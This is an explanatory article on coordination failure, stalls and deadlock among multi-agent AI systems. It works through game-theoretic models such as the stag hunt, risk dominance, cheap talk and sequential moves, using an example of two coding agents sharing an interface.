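# Coordination failure and deadlock in multi-agent AI systems

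## What it means for a group of agents to stall

A group of agents stalls when it fails to act, or settles for a worse result, because its members wait for one another. Researchers in game theory and computer science have studied this problem more or less separately. In a coordination failure, a group remains in one outcome even though every member would prefer another, because several members must act to reach the better outcome and what each does depends on what the others do. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, analyze this in terms of gains and expectations. Computer scientists encountered the problem in operating systems, where programs could wait forever for one another's resources, and called that case deadlock. Groups of AI agents can fail in either way, and the two can look alike from outside.

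Two software agents might maintain one program, with one responsible for the part that sends orders and the other for the part that receives them. The two parts communicate through an interface, a fixed format for their messages. The format is old, and both agents would do better with a new one. Each agent can either rewrite its side of the interface or patch it to keep it working as it is. If both rewrite, each gains 10. An agent that rewrites alone gains 0, because the other side cannot read the new format. An agent that patches gains 3 whatever the other does.

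| | Second agent rewrites | Second agent patches |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent rewrites** | 10, 10 | 0, 3 |
| **First agent patches** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

(The first number in each cell goes to the first agent.)

The numbers are only illustrative, but coding agents do work in roughly this position. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) describes programmers who work on separate tasks in one codebase, each through their own coding agent. It reduces the problem to two agents with different but compatible requirements, where each agent sees only its own by default. The 0 for a lone rewrite is also realistic. *CooperBench* (2026), a study of coding agents as teammates, lists building against an outdated version of a changing interface among its symptoms of failure. It also warns that two sets of changes can merge without conflict and still rest on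 incompatible assumptions.

### The terms

An agent is a system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, and acknowledges that the line between an agent and an "AI system" is not always clear. A learned agent gets its behaviour from training, either by trial and reward (reinforcement learning) or on text (language models), rather than from hand-written rules. A subsystem is a part of a larger system with its own job, like the sending half and the receiving half of the program above.

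A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one agent, and an agent "prefers" one outcome to another only in the sense that its payoff is higher. An agent's best reply is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. In the example, the best reply is to rewrite if the partner rewrites (a payoff of 10 rather than 3) and to patch if the partner patches (3 rather than 0). An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a set of choices in which each agent's choice is a best reply to the others', so no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. The example has two equilibria in which each agent makes a definite choice, one where both rewrite and one where both patch.

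*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that in an equilibrium, each agent implicitly predicts correctly what the others will do. So two agents that both patch are not making a mistake in the ordinary sense. Each predicts the other correctly and responds correctly, yet together they forgo 14 points. The paper adds that reaching a cooperative equilibrium is often harder than staying in one, because agents that have never been there have no experience of its benefits or its stability. This matters a good deal for agents that learn their behaviour from experience.

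A protocol is the set of rules for when each agent acts, what it may send, and how to settle conflicts. In a shared codebase, these rules include whether two agents can message each other and whether one can lock a file. The same two agents with the same payoffs may stall under one protocol but not another.

### Safety, liveness and the trouble with telling stuck from slow

Computer scientists divide the requirements for a system into safety, which means that nothing bad ever happens, and liveness, which means that something good eventually happens. For the two agents, safety might be "the two sides never go live with different formats", and liveness "the new format eventually goes live". Both are necessary because a system that does nothing satisfies safety, as the newsletter Computer Things observes, but not liveness.

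*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the distinction exact. It treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, in which a run that ends repeats its last state forever, and a property as the set of sequences that satisfy it. Here σ is a run, σᵢ is its first i states, and P is the property.

- P is a safety property if, for every run σ outside P, there is a point i such that σᵢβ lies outside P for every continuation β. The bad thing has happened, one can say when, and nothing that follows repairs it.
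- P is a liveness property if, for every finite beginning α, there is some continuation β such that αβ lies in P. However long the good thing has failed to come, it could still come.

They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so the pair leaves nothing out.

By the definition of liveness, no finite record of a group of agents can prove a violation. Surfing Complexity's *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024) illustrates this with a driver at a red light that does not change. The driver can't tell whether the light is slow or broken, and waiting another minute does not settle it. Similarly, if the receiving agent has heard nothing from the sending agent for six hours, the sending agent may be running a long test. This would be plain delay, in which one agent waits while the other works, and the wait ends by itself.

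Deadlock is the strict case of a stall, in which every agent in a cycle waits for something that only another agent in the cycle can provide. Sources classify it in two compatible ways. Alpern and Schneider list freedom from deadlock as a safety property. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) places permanent deadlock under liveness, because it is ruled out by the requirement that a user who submits a request eventually gets a final response. The cycle closes at a definite time, which violates safety, and as a result the response never arrives, which violates liveness. An observer who can see which agents are waiting for which can therefore identify a deadlock at once.

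In a livelock, the agents keep acting or talking but the group makes no progress. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) distinguishes deadlock, in which no agent can act, from livelock, in which the agents continuously react to each other but never reach a productive state. It also describes a loop in which repairing one deadlock causes another, and repairing the second brings back the first. A monitor that raises an alarm only when activity stops will miss a livelock.

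### Five kinds of stall

The example as it stands is a case of *risky joining*. Both agents patch, and an agent that switches to rewriting alone lowers its payoff from 3 to 0. Rewriting has a higher expected payoff than patching only if the agent thinks the chance that the other will rewrite is above 0.3. This cutoff is the agent's threshold belief. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt.

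*Holding out* requires different payoffs. Suppose the first agent to start loses 4 points designing the new format, and so ends with 6 while the follower gets 10. If both start at once, both do the design work and get 6 each. Each agent does better by starting now than by patching, but better still if the other starts, so both wait. This is close to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each prefers that the other swerve. Mutual waiting is not an equilibrium here if the agents choose once and for all, and it lasts only as long as each agent expects the other to give in soon.

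In *crossed promises*, the payoffs are the original ones, but each agent makes a binding promise to rewrite once the other has started. Both agents keep their word, so neither ever starts. Dafoe and colleagues note that a conditional commitment from one player can secure cooperation in games where it would otherwise fail, but here the agents stall because both made one.

A group can stall over *held resources*, a cause that has little to do with payoffs. Suppose that a rewrite needs exclusive access to two files. The first agent has locked the sender's file and is waiting for the receiver's, the second has locked the receiver's and is waiting for the sender's, and neither lets go until it has finished. This is deadlock in the operating-systems sense. Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971) analysed it in *System Deadlocks*, and textbooks illustrate it with philosophers at a table who each hold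 one fork and wait for another. A University of Virginia course page describes the essentials in terms of agents that hold one thing while they wait for the next, cannot take things from each other by force, and wait on one another in a circle. *DPBench* (2026), a benchmark for groups of language-model agents, uses the word deadlock in this sense.

In the last kind, *no common decision*, the agents must choose between two equally good new formats, X and Y. They get 10 each if they build the same one and 0 if they do not. The first agent announces X and the second Y. Each sees the mismatch and switches, so the first now has Y and the second X, and the cycle repeats in a livelock. Neither agent is reluctant to join, and neither holds anything that the other needs. Hammond and colleagues give the everyday example of driving, where either side of the road works as long as everyone uses the same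 one.

Stalls differ in whether one agent would gain by moving alone and whether all of them would gain by moving together. They also differ in whether the wait is circular, meaning that each agent's next step requires a step by another, and whether the agents can end the stall themselves without a change in the rules.

| Kind of stall | Does one agent gain by moving alone? | Do all gain by moving together? | Is the wait circular? | Can the agents undo it? |
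|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky joining | No: 3 falls to 0 | Yes: 3 rises to 10 | Only in their expectations; either can act | Yes, if both switch |
| Holding out | Yes: 3 rises to 6, though waiting may bring 10 | Yes: 3 rises to 6 | No; either can start | Yes, either one can |
| Crossed promises | Yes, if the other keeps its promise: 3 rises to 10 | Yes: 3 rises to 10 | Yes, through the conditions | Yes, if one starts unconditionally |
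| Held resources | No: neither can go forward | Yes, but they must take turns | Yes, through the locks | Only if one can give up its lock |
| No common decision | Yes, if the other stands still | Yes if they pick the same format, no if both swap | Not necessarily | Yes, until one of them has built its side |

The answers matter because a remedy for one row can be useless in another. Assurances that the partner is willing help an agent that fears a lone rewrite, but not two agents with crossed locks, who may already be willing. Telling both agents to be more accommodating makes the quarrel over formats worse, because the pair needs some difference between them so that only one gives way. For crossed promises, the answer in the first column depends on the wording. If the promise is "I will rewrite once you have started, *and not before*", an agent that starts first breaks its word, so the answer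 becomes no.

Actual groups do not always fit in one row. An agent may wait for a lock and also doubt that its partner will follow. The first two questions require knowing the payoffs, which for a learned agent usually have to be inferred from behaviour, because the reward its developers trained it on may not be what it acts on in a new situation.

### Two confusions

The textbook game called Deadlock is unrelated to the stalls discussed here, because neither player waits for the other and there is no failure to fix. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 1 each, and if both defect, they get 2 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting is a dominant action because it is better whatever the other player does (3 against 1, 2 against 0). Both players therefore defect, and no other outcome is better for both.

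The better-known Prisoner's Dilemma also has a dominant action, but players who both take it end up worse off than if both had cooperated. This is a failure too, but a different one from the five above. A player who is certain that the other will cooperate still gains by defecting, whereas an agent in the interface example that is certain that the other will rewrite does best to rewrite too.

A group can also stall while its agents keep working. Two agents in the patching equilibrium may close tickets, pass their tests and answer every request. The system is healthy by the usual measures of liveness, but it earns 3 per agent when it could earn 10. Looking for blocked processes won't reveal this kind of stall, because there are none. Someone has to compare what the group achieves with what it could achieve.

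### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by motive instead of mechanism. Miscoordination occurs when agents with a "mutual and clear objective" fail to align their behaviour to achieve it. The agents must rank all outcomes identically, like teammates who can only win a prize together. Two agents who both want a prize that only one can win do not qualify. Conflict is any outcome, among agents with partly different interests, that could be improved for someone without making anyone else worse off, which includes overfished lakes as well as wars. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, such as pricing algorithms that keep prices high together, so a stall among colluders would be desirable.

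The interface example doesn't fit neatly under either of the first two terms. When one agent rewrites and the other patches, one gets 0 and the other 3, so they do not rank the outcomes identically. On a strict reading, two patching agents are therefore in "conflict", though the word fits poorly because both want the same rewrite. Hammond and colleagues allow that miscoordination can also occur where interests overlap substantially without being identical, so that term could still apply.

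They expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another, though they think it may still pose risks in the near term. They argue that when agents have identical preferences, one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, because the leader has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate. That would settle the choice between formats X and Y, but it helps less with holding out, where each agent would rather be the follower.

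Shared motives do not remove the stall by themselves either. Suppose one company owns both agents and scores them as a team, so that each receives the sum of the two original payoffs. Each agent now gets 20 if both rewrite, 6 if both patch, and 3 if only one rewrites. Their preferences are identical, so in Hammond and colleagues' strict terms the failure has changed from conflict to miscoordination. But an agent that expects its partner to patch still does better to patch too.

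## The stag hunt: why the safe choice can hold a group back

The usual example of risky joining comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). A group of hunters can catch a deer only if each man keeps to his post. But if a hare runs past one of them, he chases it and does not much mind that his companions lose the deer. Rousseau didn't say how much a hare is worth compared with a share of a deer, or whether several hunters might leave for the hare. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) fills these gaps to turn the story into a game in which each hunter chooses between deer and hare. The chance of getting a hare does not depend on the others, a lone hunter never gets a deer, and a deer is worth much more than a hare.

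Skyrms finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat. They get nowhere unless both row, so a man who rows alone wastes his effort. The two coding agents with the outdated interface are in the same position.

### The threshold belief

Four numbers describe the game for an agent with one partner.

| | Partner joins | Partner stays safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent joins** | R | S |
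| **Agent stays safe** | T | P |

The game is a stag hunt if R is greater than T, P is greater than S, and R is greater than P. The first two conditions make "both join" and "both stay safe" equilibria, and the third makes "both join" the better of the two.

Let p be the probability, in the agent's estimate, that the partner joins. Joining then has an expected payoff of pR + (1 − p)S, and staying safe has pT + (1 − p)P. Joining is better when

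p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S).

Here R − T is what the agent gains by joining if the partner joins too, and P − S is what it loses by joining if the partner doesn't. Setting the two sides equal and solving for p gives the threshold belief:

p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

In the interface example, R is 10, S is 0, and T and P are both 3, so p* is 3 / (7 + 3), or 0.3. Skyrms uses payoffs of 4 for a shared deer, 3 for a hare and 0 for a failed hunt, so p* is 3 / (1 + 3), or 0.75. A hunter who is 70 per cent sure that his companion will stay at his post should therefore go for the hare, while a coding agent that is equally sure of its partner should rewrite.

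A prisoner's dilemma has no such threshold, because it has a dominant action. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives an example in which two people in a joint enterprise each choose high or low effort. They get 7 each if both choose high and 6 each if both choose low. If they differ, the one who chose low gets 8 and the other gets 5. Each person therefore gets exactly 1 more by choosing low effort, whatever the other does.

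Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms gives an example with a 60 per cent chance of another round after each one and only two strategies: always defect, or cooperate until the other player defects and then defect for good. Over the whole game, two conditional cooperators average 7.5 each, and two constant defectors average 5 each. If a constant defector meets a conditional cooperator, the defector averages 7 and the cooperator 4. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, but by the formula above, cooperating is worth trying only if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate too.

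### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced two ways to rank equilibria. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it is better for everyone than any other equilibrium. In a stag hunt, that is always "both join". In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the best reply to a partner who is equally likely to take either action. "Both join" is risk-dominant when p* is below one half, or equivalently when R + S > T + P.

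The two rankings conflict in Skyrms's example, because 4 + 0 is less than 3 + 3, but agree in the interface example, because 10 + 0 is more than 3 + 3. Two agents that know nothing about each other, and so give even odds that the other will rewrite, should rewrite, for an expected payoff of 5 against 3. This is an easy stag hunt, and the agents stall only if something has pushed the probability they assign to the other rewriting below 0.3. The most likely cause is a history in which both have always patched, so that each has only seen the other patch. The starting point matters for the same reason in agents trained by reinforcement learning, since it determines which partner behaviour they first learn to respond to.

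If patching is worth 6, the threshold rises to 0.6, and patching becomes risk-dominant even though rewriting is still payoff-dominant. When the agents' payoffs differ, Harsanyi and Selten's test adds their thresholds for joining, and rewriting is risk-dominant if the sum is less than 1. If patching is worth 3 to one agent and 6 to the other, the sum is 0.9, so rewriting is still risk-dominant for the pair, although the second agent would patch if it gave its partner even odds of joining.

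### Adding agents

Hume thought that two neighbours could easily agree to drain a shared meadow, but that a thousand people never could. The threshold shows why. Suppose the program has four parts, each with its own agent, and the new format works only if all four agents rewrite. As before, each agent gets 10 if everyone rewrites, 0 if it rewrites and any other agent does not, and 3 if it patches.

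With four agents, each still needs a chance of at least 0.3 that all three others will rewrite. If each rewrites independently with probability q, all three do so with probability q³, so q must be at least the cube root of 0.3, about 0.67. With ten agents, q must be at least the ninth root of 0.3, about 0.87.

| Agents in the group | Chance of joining that each of the others must have | Chance that all the others join, if each is 90% likely to | Expected payoff of joining in that case |
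|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 1.4 |

Rewriting becomes less worthwhile as the group grows, even if each agent is as likely to rewrite as before. If every agent is 90 per cent likely to rewrite, rewriting is worthwhile in a group of twelve but not in a group of thirteen. If every agent is only 50 per cent likely to rewrite, a pair should still rewrite, but a group of four should not. In the group of four, the chance that all three others rewrite is one in eight, so rewriting has an expected payoff of 1.25, compared with 3 for patching.

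The calculation depends heavily on the agents choosing independently. If some common cause makes all the others rewrite or all of them patch, the chance that everyone else rewrites is q, and the required value is 0.3 for a group of any size. Copies of one language model that read the same instructions may come close to this. Correlation can also make it less likely that everyone else rewrites. With ten agents that are each 90 per cent likely to rewrite, the chance that the other nine all do so can be anywhere from 0.1, if their lapses all fall on different occasions, to 0.9, if they all fall on the same ones.

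The appeal of the safe choice also depends on requiring every agent to join. Suppose a format can go live once eight of ten agents have converted, and each agent is 80 per cent likely to rewrite. The chance that at least seven of the other nine rewrite is about 0.74, compared with 0.13 for all nine. The expected payoff of rewriting therefore rises from 1.3 to 7.4. A design that tolerates a couple of agents not converting, for example by translating between formats for them, can help more than a large improvement in each agent's reliability.

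### The minimum-effort game

Rewriting need not be all or nothing. Suppose the interface carries twenty types of message, which all the agents convert in the same order, and a type works in the new format only when every agent has converted it. Each agent chooses what share of the types to convert, from 0 to 1. Its payoff is

3 + 10 × (the smallest share anyone converts) − 3 × (its own share).

If the only shares available are 0 and 1, the payoffs are the same 10, 0 and 3 as in the original game. Game theorists call the version with many levels the minimum-effort game or the weakest-link game.

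Any level of effort is an equilibrium if all the agents choose it. Suppose they all convert half of the message types and get 6.5 each. An agent that converts three quarters while the others stay at half gets only 5.75, because its extra work doesn't raise the minimum. An agent that converts only a quarter saves some work but lowers the minimum, and gets 4.75. With twenty message types there are 21 such equilibria, each better for everyone than the one below it.

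Each step up is a small stag hunt. An agent that converts one more type gains 0.35 if all the others convert it too and loses 0.15 if any of them does not, so the threshold is again 0.3. Larger groups have the same difficulty as before at every step, and laboratory experiments on this game, which Skyrms cites in support of Hume, show the same for people. A group can also stop partway, which is harder to spot than never starting, because the records show that every agent converted something and none fell behind.

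### What noise selects

Both outcomes of a stag hunt are equilibria, so equilibrium alone cannot explain which one a group ends up in. In 1993 several economists showed that small amounts of noise can determine which one it is.

Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Young, studied populations whose members adapt and occasionally make mistakes. Suppose a hundred agents meet in random pairs to play the interface game. Each normally chooses the best reply to what the population did last time, but occasionally one switches at random. If everyone patches, about 30 agents must switch at once before the rest follow, because rewriting becomes the best reply when the chance of meeting a rewriter reaches 0.3. Moving the population back to patching takes about 70 simultaneous switches. Both events are rare, but the second is so much rarer that the population spends nearly all its time rewriting.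 With Skyrms's numbers, it takes 75 switches to move the population from hare to stag and 25 to move it back, so it spends nearly all its time hunting hare. Random mistakes therefore favour the risk-dominant equilibrium, which is not always the safe one.

This change could take longer than any real population lasts. If each agent slips once in a hundred rounds, the chance that 30 of them slip in the same round is around 10⁻³⁵. Skyrms describes work by Ellison, also from 1993, showing that the change can be fast when agents stand in a circle and play only with their neighbours. In the interface example, if two adjacent agents slip into rewriting, each has one neighbour that rewrites and one that patches. Each then has a 0.5 chance of being matched with a rewriter, which is above the 0.3 needed, so both keep rewriting. The next agents along the circle see the same mixture and start rewriting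 too, until everyone does. In Skyrms's game, hare hunting spreads this way, and he concludes that cooperation in small groups with local interaction can collapse very quickly.

Who meets whom can also change the outcome. In an example from Skyrms, one central member plays with everybody and revises his strategy less often than they do. If he switches to either strategy, the others probably follow within two rounds. The group spends about half its time at each equilibrium. In work with Robin Pemantle, Skyrms let agents learn whom to play with, and stag hunters learned to seek out other stag hunters. If agents change partners faster than strategies and occasionally imitate whoever is doing best, the hare hunters gradually become stag hunters. If they instead choose the best reply to their last partner, the group splits into stag hunters and hare hunters, and the two groups never meet.

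Carlsson and van Damme also arrived at risk dominance, but with a different argument, in which two players play once and are slightly unsure of the payoffs. To apply it to the interface example, let x be the value of patching, which is the same for both agents. At first, every value of x from −2 to 12 is equally likely. If both agents rewrite, each still gets 10, and an agent that rewrites alone still gets 0. Each agent then receives a private estimate of x that is off by at most 0.1.

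1. An agent whose estimate is above 10.1 knows that patching beats even a joint rewrite, so it patches whatever it thinks of its partner.
2. An agent whose estimate is exactly 10.1 should think its partner's estimate equally likely to be higher or lower than its own. If it is higher, the partner patches. The chance that the partner rewrites is therefore at most one half, so rewriting is worth at most 5. Patching is worth about 10.1. The agent patches, and so does one with a slightly lower estimate.
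3. The same step now repeats from the lower estimate. Whenever agents patch above some cutoff k, an agent exactly at k expects at most 5 from rewriting and k from patching. As long as k is above 5, it patches, and the cutoff moves down.
4. From the other end, an agent whose estimate is below −0.1 rewrites whatever its partner does, because even a lone rewrite beats patching. An agent just at the edge of that range gives its partner at least an even chance of rewriting, so it expects at least 5 from rewriting. This cutoff moves up as long as it is below 5.
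5. The two cutoffs meet at 5. Agents rewrite if their estimate is lower and patch if it is higher.

A patch value of 5 makes p* exactly one half, so each agent ends up choosing the risk-dominant action. With the original value of 3, both rewrite. With a value of 7, both patch, although each knows to within 0.1 that a joint rewrite would bring it 3 more. The first agent patches because the second may have a slightly higher estimate, and may in turn suspect the first of having one higher still, and so on up to 10. Two estimates can differ by at most 0.2, so this chain has at least fifteen links. An actual agent is unlikely to work through them all, so the result probably describes where behaviour can settle better than it describes how an agent thinks.

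Shin, Rob and Morris (1995), in *p-Dominance and Belief Potential*, extend this logic to games with more than two actions. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's action is the best reply whenever the others play their part with probability at least p. The joint rewrite is 0.3-dominant and joint patching is 0.7-dominant. The "belief potential" of the players' information is, roughly, a measure of how strongly beliefs about one situation carry over to others. If players lack common knowledge of the game and an equilibrium has a p below the belief potential, it is the only equilibrium they can reach.

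Harsanyi and Selten's definition of risk dominance and Carlsson and van Damme's noise argument can give different answers in groups of more than two, as they do for the four coding agents. Harsanyi and Selten assume that each of the other three agents starts with a belief about how likely the rest are to rewrite, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each rewrites if its belief is above 0.3, which happens with probability 0.7. The probability that all three rewrite is then 0.34, just above the required 0.3, so rewriting is risk-dominant. In Carlsson and van Damme's analysis, an agent at the cutoff assigns equal probability to none, one, two or three of the others rewriting. The probability that all three rewrite is then only 0.25, so the agent patches. The two methods agree for other group sizes, favouring rewriting with two or three agents and patching with five or more.

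### Should rational agents simply choose the better equilibrium?

All this conflicts with a strong intuition. If both agents can see that a joint rewrite is best for both, it seems that two rational agents would just do it. Harsanyi and Selten agreed, and where their two criteria conflicted they gave priority to payoff dominance. Their case rests on three premises:

- A theory of rational play should name one equilibrium for every game, using nothing but the structure of the game.
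- The players know this theory, and each knows that the others know it.
- If one equilibrium is better for everybody than any other, rational players can rely on each other to aim for it.

The argument concludes that each agent expects the others to join, which makes joining the best reply. Critics reject the third premise because it assumes the trust that the argument was supposed to justify. An agent controls only its own action, and it has a reason to rewrite if it expects its partner to rewrite. The partner is in the same position, so their shared preference for the joint rewrite gives neither of them evidence that it will happen.

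Payoff dominance also responds to payoff changes that should not affect an agent's choice. Suppose each agent gets a bonus of 8 whenever its *partner* patches. Neither agent can affect its own bonus, so the best replies and the threshold of 0.3 do not change. But joint patching now brings 11 each and joint rewriting 10, so an agent that follows payoff dominance would switch from rewriting to patching. The bonus does not affect risk dominance, which in a two-by-two game depends only on the thresholds.

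Harsanyi and Selten conceded in the postscript to their book that their arguments for giving priority to payoff dominance were not compelling. Harsanyi (1995) then proposed a replacement without this priority in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*. The new theory estimates how probable each equilibrium is from the strength of each player's incentive to use each strategy, and selects the most probable one.

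Hi-Lo is a simpler game than the stag hunt. Two agents each choose format X or Y. They get 10 each if both choose X, 3 each if both choose Y, and 0 if they differ. Almost anybody would choose X. But an agent that considers only its best response to its partner's choice will conclude that it should match that choice, and it cannot predict the choice just by assuming that both agents are rational.

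Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed theories of team reasoning to explain why X is the rational choice. On their account, a group can be an agent, so a member can ask "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?". The member looks for the combination of actions that best serves the group, then does its own part. In Hi-Lo that means choosing X, and in the interface example it means rewriting. The member doesn't start by predicting what its partner will do, so the regress of mutual expectations never begins.

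The objection is that this works only for agents that identify with the group. *Team reasoning and the rational choice of payoff-dominant outcomes in games* includes that condition in its claim that choosing the payoff-dominant outcome can be rational. If the partner does not identify with the group, a team reasoner that rewrites gets 0, like any other lone rewriter. Sugden therefore requires some assurance that the others are also reasoning as a team, while Bacharach lets the team's plan allow for members who may not be. In the interface example, suppose that each agent is a team reasoner with probability w and otherwise patches. The plan "team reasoners rewrite" then does better for the group than patching only if w is above 0.3. This is the same threshold as before, but the uncertainty is now about how the partner reasons.

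Team reasoning also differs from a shared score. A shared score gives the agents the same goal, but each can still choose its own best reply to what it predicts the other will do.

### Can a promise to join carry information?

The obvious remedy is for one agent to tell the other that it will rewrite. In a stag hunt such a message is cheap talk, meaning that it neither changes the payoffs nor commits the sender, and Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that it may also convey no information. Farrell and Rabin retell his example with two hunters, Artemis and Calliope. They get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8, because she has no competition for the rabbits.

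Artemis says, "I plan to hunt stag." If she thinks Calliope believes her, she expects Calliope to hunt stag, so her own best choice is to hunt stag too. Farrell and Rabin call this kind of message self-committing, because the speaker has a reason to carry it out if it is believed. But suppose Artemis has already decided to hunt rabbits. She would still like Calliope to hunt stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. She would say the same thing whatever she intended, so Calliope learns nothing from it. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants it believed only when it is true, and this one is not, because Artemis wants Calliope to believe it either way. This argument, which is Aumann's, applies whenever T (here 8) is greater than P (here 7).

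Farrell and Rabin accept that this argument has force but still suspect that talk will "do a good deal" to get the hunters to the stag. They give the example of a firm that invites a competitor to restrict output. The firm wants the competitor to accept even if it plans to cheat, so by Aumann's reasoning the invitation is uninformative. Antitrust law nevertheless discourages such conversations, and they think the experimental evidence generally supports the law. They add that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should, though this may not be true of a given learned agent. Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, traces the dispute to what each side requires of a credible message. Farrell requires only that it be self-committing, while Aumann requires it to be self-signalling too. Lo's own model also assumes that the players have common knowledge of their language.

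In the interface example, T and P are both 3. An agent that intends to patch gets 3 whatever its partner does, so it has no reason to lie about its plans or to tell the truth. Aumann's argument does not quite apply, but the message isn't fully self-signalling either. If the partner's rewrite also fixed a few bugs for an agent that patches, T might be 3.1, and a patcher would want to claim it was rewriting. If the rewrite instead made the patch slightly harder to maintain, T might be 2.9, and a patcher would want its partner to know the truth. The threshold is about 0.30 in either case, so a change too small to affect whether rewriting is worthwhile can determine whether a promise to rewrite is credible.

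Even an unreliable message can be enough when the threshold is low. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its partner will rewrite, and that rewriters always announce it. In the interface example, the announcement lifts that chance above the 0.3 threshold as long as fewer than 58 per cent of patchers also claim they will rewrite. In Aumann's game the threshold is 7/8, and with the same 20 per cent starting chance, the announcement is enough only if fewer than one in 28 rabbit hunters falsely claims to be hunting stag. So Farrell and Rabin may be right about games like the first, and Aumann about games like the second.

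Scoring the two coding agents as a team lowers the threshold and changes the incentive to lie. With the summed payoffs, T is 3 and P is 6, and the threshold falls to 0.15. An agent that intends to patch now loses 3 if it falsely promises to rewrite and its partner rewrites as a result, so it does best to announce that it will patch.

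## Who moves first, and how the others know

A promise to rewrite commits nobody, but a finished rewrite is hard to doubt. Suppose the first coding agent chooses before the second and cannot take its choice back, and the second sees the result before it chooses. Game theorists solve such a game backwards, starting with the last choice:

1. The second agent's best reply is to copy what it sees, so it rewrites after a rewrite and patches after a patch.
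2. The first agent can work this out. Rewriting will bring it 10 and patching 3, so it rewrites.

This works for any stag hunt, however high the threshold belief p*, because the follower no longer has to guess what the first agent will do. The first agent still takes some risk, since rewriting is its better choice only if the second is more than 30 per cent likely to follow. But that likelihood no longer depends on what the second expects the first to do, only on whether the second notices the finished rewrite and responds sensibly.

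The reasoning extends to longer queues. Gale (1995), in *Dynamic coordination games*, credits Bryant with the idea of solving coordination problems by having players decide in sequence, and notes that the result follows trivially if every player has a fixed place in the queue. The chance of an error still grows with the number of followers. If each of nine followers is 90 per cent likely to respond as it should, the first of ten agents has an expected payoff of only 3.9 from rewriting, the same as when all ten chose at once.

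The argument relies on five conditions:

- The follower sees the move before it chooses, and the leader can count on that.
- The leader cannot undo the move. If the first agent could restore its old code at any time, the second could not be sure that the new format would still be there when it finished its own side.
- The leader knows that the follower would rather join than stay safe.
- The order is fixed, so the leader cannot wait for someone else to lead.
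- Going first costs no more than following.

### Willing followers and no leader

The third condition fails when agents do not know each other's preferences. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, found that an industry can get trapped in an inferior standard when a better one is available if its firms have incomplete information. They called this excess inertia. It cannot occur if the firms have identical preferences and complete information.

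A version of the interface example shows how this happens. Suppose patching is worth a different amount to each agent, every amount from 0 to 15 is equally likely, and each agent knows only its own. Each agent still gets 10 if both rewrite, and an agent that rewrites alone gets 0. Each can rewrite in the first week, or wait to see what its partner does and decide in the second.

An agent that values patching at less than 10 will follow a partner that has started, but it will start first only if that value is below 5. At exactly 5, starting and waiting are equally good. Starting succeeds if the partner's value is below 10, which has a probability of two thirds, so it is worth 6.7 on average. Waiting brings 10 if the partner starts, which has a probability of one third, and 5 otherwise, so it also averages 6.7.

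If both values lie between 5 and 10, each agent would follow but neither starts. Each then learns from the other's silence that its partner's value is above 5, which lowers the chance that the partner is willing at all from two thirds to one half. A rewrite in the second week is now worth at most 5, so both agents patch. This happens to one pair in nine, or a quarter of the pairs in which both agents would gain from a joint rewrite.

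Farrell and Saloner also discuss how far communication can solve the problem. In this example, if either agent truthfully says "I would follow", the other can start without risk. As in the original game, an agent that is going to patch anyway has no reason to lie about it. People often form committees to have this exchange before anyone commits.

In *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986) later identified a second source of inertia. If users must move to a new standard gradually, the early ones bear most of the burden of being incompatible with everyone else. Conversely, the prospect of being stranded on the old standard after others leave can push a group into switching when it should not.

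### Many agents, each free to wait

In Gale's model, investors choose when to move instead of following a fixed queue. Each can invest once, for a fixed cost, and from then on earns revenue that rises with the share of investors who have joined. They would all do best if everyone invested on the first day, because they discount the future and gain nothing as a group from waiting. But anyone who invests ahead of the rest loses money until enough others join.

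If investors can react to each other fast enough, they all invest almost immediately in every equilibrium. Once enough of them have invested, the rest will invest regardless. The investor who would complete that group knows the others will follow, so it invests too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier investor, back to the first. But for any fixed reaction time, Gale also found equilibria in which the delay grows in proportion to the number of investors.

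Suppose there are ten agents, each benefits from investing once more than half have invested, and they check on each other once a day. In one equilibrium, all ten invest on day six. If one invests on day one instead, the other nine see this on day two but still wait until day six, because each expects the rest to do so. The early investor gains nothing by going first, so it might as well wait. With twenty agents, the date becomes day eleven. If the ten agents check once a second, they invest after five seconds, which explains how both of Gale's results can be true.

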